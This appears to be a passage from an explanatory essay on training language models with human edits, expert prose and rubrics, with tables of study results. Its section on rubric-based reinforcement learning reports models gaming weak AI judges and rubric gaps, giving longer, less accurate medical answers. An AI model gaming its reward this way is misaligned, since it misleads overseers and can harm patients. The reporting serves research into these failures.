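$$\log \rho(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Both versions begin with the same sentences, so the terms for those sentences cancel exactly. The terms for shared sentences after the edit cancel only roughly, because those sentences follow different text. Training therefore concentrates on the blanket and its replacement. Two replies written separately would differ throughout, and the model would have to learn which differences mattered.

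Finally, the developer can train a model to edit, using the request and the draft with the blanket as input and the edited paragraph as output. The model can then revise other drafts, including ones written by other models.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an editing model for general assistants. Annotators wrote feedback on AI replies, and other annotators edited 14,461 of the replies to address it. After SFT on these edits, the model often returned the original reply unchanged. Copying gets most of the words right because human editors usually leave most of a reply alone. The paper therefore added preference pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged reply or an edit that ignored the feedback.

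In the finished system, one model answers, another criticises the answer and a third edits it. The system scored 92.7 on Arena-Hard in March 2025, slightly above DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. But it reached that score by generating many drafts, criticisms and edits for each question, so the score doesn't measure how much the human edits contributed.

### How far the editor goes

SFT treats the edited text as a good reply, while preference training assumes only that it is better than the draft. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out why this matters. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability that a user turns a given reply into the ideal one. Under their assumptions about how people edit,

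$$\text{distance(edited replies, ideal)} \le (1-\gamma) \times \text{distance(model's replies, ideal)}$$

where the distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, editing closes at least 70% of the gap. If it is 0.1, editing may close only 10%, and SFT would teach the model to stop there. Preference training can continue in the same direction beyond the edited text, much as Geng and colleagues found with their section headings.

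Misra and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 32B simulate users who edited summaries and emails by Llama 3.1 8B to suit a hidden list of preferences. A thorough user applied the whole list, while a partial user applied only some of it each time. The researchers then measured how much a thorough user still had to edit after training. They divided the number of word changes by the length of the reply.

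| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT on partial edits achieved very little, as the theory predicts. Combining the two losses worked much better than either alone on summaries, but not on emails. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model on translators' corrections. They also got their best results with both methods, using SFT first and then preference training.

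Edits also go out of date, because people who correct a draft keep much of its wording. *StalePO* (2026) compares 24,220 human corrections of an older English–Hindi translation system's output with the output of a newer model. The corrections were closer to the old system's output in 55.3% of cases, more than twice as often as they were closer to the new model's. A better translation can then score worse because it doesn't resemble the old draft.

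Some editors make large changes. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI-text detectors, 25 experienced editors revised 2,187 assistant replies. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each reply, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Some said that rewriting whole sections worked better than correcting parts of them. A preference pair made from such an edit is nearly as hard to learn from as two separate replies.

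### What professional writers change

The edit to the kitchen scene comes from a collection called LAMP. To build it, Chakrabarty and colleagues turned published paragraphs, mostly New Yorker fiction, into writing requests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B generated 1,057 paragraphs from these requests, and 18 writers with formal training in creative writing made 8,035 edits to them.

Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The three models had much the same faults and received similar quality scores. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs.

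The writers earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. That is $4 per paragraph, about three times the price Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human preference example.

Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. Each paragraph got three rankings, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had already seen.

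| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by the model that wrote it | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.51 |

The models edited with the help of examples from the writers. In half of the paragraphs, a writer had marked the passages that needed work, and in the other half the model had to find them itself. The models' edits had the same average rank either way, so the models could evidently find weak passages well enough but were worse at replacing them. However, the people who ranked the edits had edited other paragraphs in the same project, so they had learned the same list of faults.

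### A reward model built from edits

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,000 edited paragraphs with these scores to train a small reward model for writing quality. They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five sources:

| What the test compares | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | AI-text detector |
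|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Long stories by people and models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs and their edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Replies in Chatbot Arena | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

*(Share of comparisons in which the judge chose the version that people preferred. Experts made the choices in the first four tests and site visitors in the last.)*

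The reward model's ten-point lead over o3 comes largely from the first row, where recognising AI text is enough to get nearly everything right. Without that row, the lead is about four points. The reward model did much better than o3 on edited paragraphs, but these came from the same project as its training data. On pairs of human texts, it was no better than o3. It had learned the taste of a particular group of writers, and was close to chance at predicting ordinary visitors' votes.

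That taste was still useful for choosing among edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the writers' edits and had them produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 new model-written drafts. They discarded versions that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. With 1 being best, the average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit. Choosing the highest-scoring edit therefore helped considerably more than picking one at random.

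### Marking faults and leaving the rewriting to a model

If people's main contribution is to say what needs changing, they may not have to write the new text. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), using answers to demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia pages and research papers.

Four annotators read pairs of answers by Llama 3.1 8B. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy" or "it repeats itself unnecessarily", and chose the better answer. Llama then rewrote each answer, correcting one disliked passage at a time. An answer with five disliked passages therefore had six versions, including the original, and each version was paired with the next to form a preference pair. The 277 annotated answers gave 1,303 such pairs.

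People compared models trained on different uses of this feedback, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Plain A/B choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against one correction | 1525 |
| Original answer against the final rewrite | 1612 |
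| Each step against the one before | 1634 |

A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Stepwise rewriting's 169-point lead over plain A/B choices therefore corresponds to an expected win rate of about 73%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 81%. The interval is wide because the test had only 263 human comparisons across seven models. The small difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

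Marking the passages added little work because the annotators had to read both answers closely anyway. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for a plain A/B choice.

The experiment compares two uses of annotators' time, and marking passages looks better. It can't show that the marks themselves caused the improvement, because Llama did all the rewriting, and CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test having the model mark its own faults or rewrite without human marks. In Jin and colleagues' work on users' corrections, most of the gain came from replies that a model wrote without any feedback.

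The rewrites were useless as SFT targets but worked well in preference pairs. This may be because they were in Llama's own style, so the model had little new to learn from SFT, while a pair isolates what changed. Similarity between versions can also cause problems in preference training. Ordinary DPO on the stepwise pairs sometimes ruined the model, and a variant designed for close comparisons worked better.

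### Edits that add what the model couldn't know

A doctor editing an AI-written summary may add a test result that was not in the records the model received. The edit improves the summary, but a model trained on it learns to make up plausible test results.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 notes from a commercial product that drafts notes from medical consultations. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support.

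Those notes are private, so the training experiments used a public dataset that is partly simulated. Its 5,821 hospital stays and the clinicians' summaries of them are real. Three small models wrote new drafts from the earlier notes, and GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's summary in content and style. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and found them all reasonable.

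The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its own drafts:

| Model | Overlap with clinicians' summaries, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

*(Overlap counts shared medical terms, from 0 to 1. Accuracy runs from 1 to 5 and measures whether the patient's notes support the summary.)*

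The models mentioned more of what clinicians considered important, but they also made more claims that the notes didn't support. Judged by overlap alone, the training would have looked successful.

Filtering the edits largely solved the problem. GPT-5.5 split each revision into single changes and labelled them by type, and the researchers undid every clinical change that the notes didn't support. Models trained on the remaining edits generally improved on overlap with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained one in nine cases.

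A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal habits, such as a preference for bullet points. Overlap improved less with this filter, and GPT-5.5's judgments about which edits were personal matched the experts' in only 13 of 25 cases.

GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and filtered them, which may have made the filtering easier than it would be with real edits. The main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. The simulation also turned every draft into a complete clinician's summary, whereas a busy doctor might correct one dose and sign.

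The same problem can arise in ordinary chat data. If a user adds a meeting time to an email that an assistant drafted, the email improves, but it makes a poor training target unless the time was in the conversation.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Published books contain human prose that was not written to train chat models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested what a model can learn from one author's complete works.

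In one study, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts by the author they were imitating, a description of that author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same material in a prompt.

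The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained each copy to produce its author's excerpts from the descriptions. The training data excluded the passages on which the writing tasks were based.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They judged separately which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written. No writer judged their own work.

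The researchers report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds in its favour are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds in favour of the human passage are $(1-p)/p$. The reported figures match the first divided by the second:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and values above 1 favour the AI. The ratio is the square of the AI's odds of winning, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the AI passage winning 74% of the time, or about three wins for every loss rather than eight.

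| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

*(Odds ratios, with the corresponding share of choices for the AI passage in brackets.)*

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preferences on both style and quality. Afterward, they modestly preferred the AI's quality, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 63%. General readers had no clear preference on style before fine-tuning and already preferred the AI's quality, so fine-tuning mostly strengthened their existing preference.

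The two groups seem to look for different things. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that general readers mostly explained their choices by flow, clarity and emotional effect, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.12 for the fine-tuned passages, compared with 0.67 among the writers.

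Fine-tuning removed many of the same habits that LAMP's writers had edited out. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was and how much the writers disliked it, and afterwards they explained almost none of it.

This is good evidence that human prose, even when its style is unfamiliar to the model, can teach what 20 examples in a prompt did not. The amount of text mattered little. Authors with more published work didn't get better imitations, and the median cost of training and generating text was $81 per author. That figure leaves out the years the authors spent writing the books, and any payment for the right to train on them. (The researchers argue that training a model to imitate one author in this way should not count as fair use under American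 copyright law.)

The comparison before and after fine-tuning isn't perfectly controlled. The prompted passages came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned passages came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. Each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, which readers compared with three human ones. All the models date from 2024, and a current model might need less fine-tuning.

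The results are much weaker evidence about assistants. Each model was fine-tuned only to turn a detailed description into a short passage in one author's voice. Nobody tested whether it could still answer questions correctly, follow an unusual instruction or hold a conversation. Adding novels to an assistant's training data might improve its prose, or it might make the assistant use a novelist's style where it doesn't belong, such as in an answer about tax. The study also had no model trained on AI-written imitations of the same authors, so it can't measure how much better the real books were as training data.

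## Who writes the criteria

A written criterion can settle thousands of comparisons because a model can apply it to every new reply, whereas a preference label settles one comparison and an edit corrects one reply. All AI judges work from some instructions, so whoever writes them shapes the resulting data without labelling any of it.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful replies. They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests.

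1. The helpful model answers a message that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an (invented) app called VeryEasyHack.
2. A fixed instruction tells the model to look for anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. The model notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite the reply. The new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
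4. The model repeats this criticism and rewriting until it has four revisions, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tune a base model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each provoking message. A separate model compares them under another random principle, such as which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Its probabilities for the two options become the label.
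6. A reward model learns from these labels and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Training then continues as in RLHF.

People still supplied a good deal:

| Part of the data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | None |
| Messages meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |

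*(The reinforcement learning stage used nearly a million further messages, all written by models.)*

People also wrote worked examples of criticisms, revisions and comparisons, because the model otherwise sometimes confused the steps.

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and think a wider group of people should write them in future. Using more principles didn't make the model's revisions of its replies less harmful, though the researchers expected it to make them more varied. The model's criticisms of its original replies were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still better than the originals. For large models, revising without criticizing first worked almost as well.

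The comparison with human labels partly reflects different instructions. Crowdworkers who labelled the older human data simply chose the more harmful or the less harmful reply, which tended to reward refusing to engage. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The model trained on human labels had learned from the older data, so some of the AI labels' advantage on harmlessness probably came from better criteria.

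### Scoring a reply against a rubric

Constitutional principles have to suit any conversation, whereas a rubric can list what a good reply to one prompt should contain. Some rubrics score a few broad qualities, such as clarity, while others consist entirely of yes-or-no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational assessment. According to the paper, developers used rubrics for language models mainly for evaluation until 2023, then began to use them in training.

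Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define a reply's score as the weighted share of criteria it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if an AI judge finds that the reply meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

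Suppose reply A recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation. Reply B works through the formula with the patient's figures and recommends all 780 mEq at once. With the criteria slightly simplified, the scores are:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
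| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the figures indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 5.3 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 |

Reply B narrowly wins, although the dose it gives is about five times the recommended one. In the original rubric, two of the criteria that B meets in this table also require some caution about the treatment. A judge that enforced that requirement would give B only 0.32.

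Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall in their tests than adding up fixed weights.

### Training with human and AI rubrics

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its prompts for testing and used about 3,500 others for training. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 16 replies to each training prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and its ratings were the reward for reinforcement learning. The runs below differ only in the information the judge received, except for the first row, which shows ordinary SFT.

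| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics scored 2.8 points higher than training with rubrics that a model wrote alone, but 1.1 points lower than training with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. In a separate test with slightly more training prompts, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote alone led to a score of 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the score with the physicians' rubrics.

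These differences are small and reported without margins of error. If scores for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, each average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point, before counting any randomness in training. The test may also favour the physicians' rubrics, since its own rubrics come from the same project.

Having a rubric made more difference to the score than who wrote it. A rubric written by a model alone raised the score by eight points over a judge with no rubric. The model writing the rubrics didn't need to be powerful. The score was 31.9% with rubrics written by the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B.

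The best rubrics may still have relied on human expertise through the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues use these answers as a substitute for expert guidance, but either an expert or a stronger model can write them. A physician who writes an answer instead of a list of criteria still supplies medical knowledge.

That knowledge seems more useful for writing rubrics than for writing replies to imitate. SFT on the expert answers gave the lowest score in the table. A later study of HealthBench found that the answers themselves don't score especially well on the physicians' criteria, which may be one reason. Physicians can evidently list more things that a good reply should contain than they include when they write one.

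### Judging with someone else's criteria

The human advantage looks far larger in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI judges. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs of replies chosen from existing preference datasets. In many pairs, the worse reply is longer, better formatted or more confident.

For each prompt, two annotators separately wrote short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged them. They saw the prompt but not the two replies, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winner. Judges then chose between the replies with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one.

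| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

*(Share of pairs in which the judge chose the reply that people preferred.)*

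Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, about 26 points on average. Extra computing didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two human criteria per prompt.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the reply to ask for the missing rate. The AI rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the reply assumes, so the judge using it prefers a reply that makes up a rate of 3%.

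Five automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched ones hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't list it. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the automatic criteria missed something important.

Even with human-written criteria, a judge sometimes noted that a reply failed an essential requirement and then chose it anyway because its explanation was clearer.

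RubricBench measures judging accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chat model with either kind of rubric, so the 26-point gain doesn't imply an equal gain for a trained model. They also selected pairs to mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. In training, a rubric that misses half the important criteria can still favour better replies on average over thousands of prompts, which may explain why the human advantage was so much smaller in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

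### Writing rubrics automatically

The judges in RubricBench mostly wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) instead test each criterion on example replies. They work at Handshake AI, which sells training data.

Rubricon first has a model draft five rubrics for a prompt. It then checks the criteria against replies from a strong model and a weak one, and computes for each criterion $c$

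$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong replies} - \text{pass rate of weak replies}$$

If four of five strong replies meet a criterion and one of three weak ones does, $e$ is $0.80 - 0.33 = 0.47$. A criterion that every reply meets has an $e$ of zero and is useless for ranking them. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average.

Next, it looks for missing criteria. It takes useful ones from the rejected drafts, checks that the rubric covers every request in the prompt, and generates deliberately poor replies to see which faults the rubric misses. It has a model write a reply that meets every criterion and asks a reviewer what the reply still lacks. Finally, it removes criteria that weak replies meet more often than strong ones do, or that an evasive reply could satisfy. A second round of adding and removing criteria improved the rubrics further.

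An example from HealthBench shows why removal matters. A user's friend has eaten peanuts and his throat is swelling, and the user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. Replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both advise calling emergency services at once. On the physicians' rubric, Claude's reply scores 0.338 and Gemini's scores 0.208.

Rubricon's first draft also put Claude ahead, by 0.042. Rubricon then added more criteria, including one that a reply shouldn't state with certainty that the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude's reply was certain, while Gemini's said only that it "could be" anaphylaxis, and Gemini moved ahead by 0.024. After Rubricon removed this and several other criteria, Claude led by 0.056. The rejected criterion rewards hedging in an emergency, though it sounds sensible, and the physicians' rubric has no equivalent.

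Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank replies from eight models and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The rank correlation averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, against 0.393 for the best earlier method and 0.359 for a single draft. That is still far from a match, but it's hard to say how far because the study didn't include a second group of experts, whose rubrics for the same prompts wouldn't have matched the first group's perfectly either.

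On RubricBench, Rubricon chose the preferred reply 59.8% of the time. That figure covers only comparisons in which the two scores differed by more than 0.10, about half of the total, so it isn't directly comparable with the results in the table above. But leaving out close calls would normally raise a score, and human rubrics reached 73% to 85% on all the pairs, so most of the gap seems to remain.

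Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. On 500 other prompts, graded with physicians' rubrics, the model scored 73.9% after training with Rubricon's rubrics and 70.8% after training with rubrics from the best earlier method (95% interval for the difference: 2.1 to 4.3 points). They used the physicians' rubrics to choose the training settings, but didn't include a model trained with the physicians' rubrics in the comparison. The result therefore shows that Rubricon beats another automatic method, but not how its rubrics compare with those people write.

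Rubricon sometimes had human help. It received an expert's answer to each HealthBench prompt, and an expert's step-by-step reasoning for a finance and law benchmark.

### Higher scores for worse answers

A rubric, like a reward model, only approximates what makes a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two ways the score can rise without a matching improvement in the answers.

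A weak judge can give credit for criteria that a reply doesn't meet. For example, it may accept one item where the criterion asks for two, or treat something as stated when the reply only implies it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three frontier models check the results. All three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end of training, so the model was increasingly exploiting the judge's mistakes. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

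The rubric also leaves things out, and a better judge didn't solve that problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. Training had improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but had lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

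Most of the criteria checked that something was present, and these made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that checked whether a claim was true or that something was absent made up 8.6%. It's much harder to list all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated than to list facts it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

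*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a reply can offset a missed decision with easy points elsewhere, as reply B did in the bicarbonate example. After training of this kind, Qwen3 4B answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text.

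The proposed remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the formula, the arithmetic and the recommended dose form one group, the two criteria about risk another, and the two about the patient's condition a third. Both replies fail the first group. Reply A scores $1.6/5.3 = 0.30$ and reply B $1.0/5.3 = 0.19$, so A, the safer reply, wins. But if the dose were grouped with the criteria about risk, and the arithmetic with those about the patient's condition, B would still win by 0.51 to 0.49. Someone has to decide which criteria belong together, and that decision can determine the winner.

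The paper tested the idea with two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed rubric for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on shared criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training of Qwen3 4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
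| Weighted sum, shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups, rewritten with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing how the criteria were combined, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making the replies shorter recovered almost none. Every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one. In science, regrouping the original criteria helped much less, and rewriting them mattered more. An AI judge did all the scoring, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a judge from another company ranked the methods almost identically.

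Neither study directly tested whether human-written rubrics would prevent this, because both took their medical training rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. There are still good reasons to doubt that they would. The coverage criteria came from physicians, yet a developer who watched only the coverage score would have seen steady progress while appropriateness halved. Physicians' rubrics also mostly reward content that is present. In HealthBench, such criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carry 22.5%.

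The clearest evidence comes from Constitutional AI, where people wrote all the principles. When Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long, it became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. The model learned phrases that the criteria happened to reward, even though people had written those criteria. Human authorship did make the problem easier to fix, because the researchers could rewrite the principles to discourage overreaction instead of collecting new labels.

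People may still be better than AI at writing criteria for what a reply should avoid. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the AI-written criteria about likely mistakes made no difference to the score. They suggest that writing useful criteria of this kind takes human intuition and expertise, because the writer has to anticipate how a model will go wrong.

### What professionals write

The human work in these rubrics is very different from the crowdwork of 2022. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench. Experts wrote the rubrics for PRBench's questions in finance and law, and for ProfBench's in consulting, finance and the sciences. Tkachenko and colleagues report that a dataset of this kind can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. After filtering out the shortest rubrics, they found an average of about 15 criteria per task in HealthBench, 17 in PRBench and 31 in ProfBench.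 For PRBench, experts also wrote out their reasoning step by step.

An expert rubric costs much more than a preference label, but a developer can use it to score many replies, while a preference label covers only the two that the annotator saw. In Rubricon's training run, the model generated eight replies to each prompt in each of eight passes through the data, so every rubric scored about 64 replies. If an expert charged $50 for a rubric (an invented figure), that would come to about 78 cents per scored reply, and less with further use.

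Models can also take over applying the criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues themselves judged whether replies met 367 criteria from ProfBench. They agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, while GPT-5 mini agreed 72.5%. So an AI judge can apply an expert's criteria better than educated people outside the field, even though models write much worse criteria than people do in RubricBench.

But expert rubrics vary in quality. Tkachenko and colleagues rejected many of the datasets they reviewed. They also dropped ProfBench's chemistry section, where some criteria were vague and others demanded inconsistent numerical precision. And buyers can't be sure that the expert wrote the rubric, because some contractors have AI do their work.

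Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve automatic rubrics, and say this saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing them from scratch. Their company has a commercial interest in both the software and the experts, and they don't report how long the review takes or how much it improves the trained model. An expert who starts from a plausible draft may overlook what is missing from it, such as the interest rate in the savings question.
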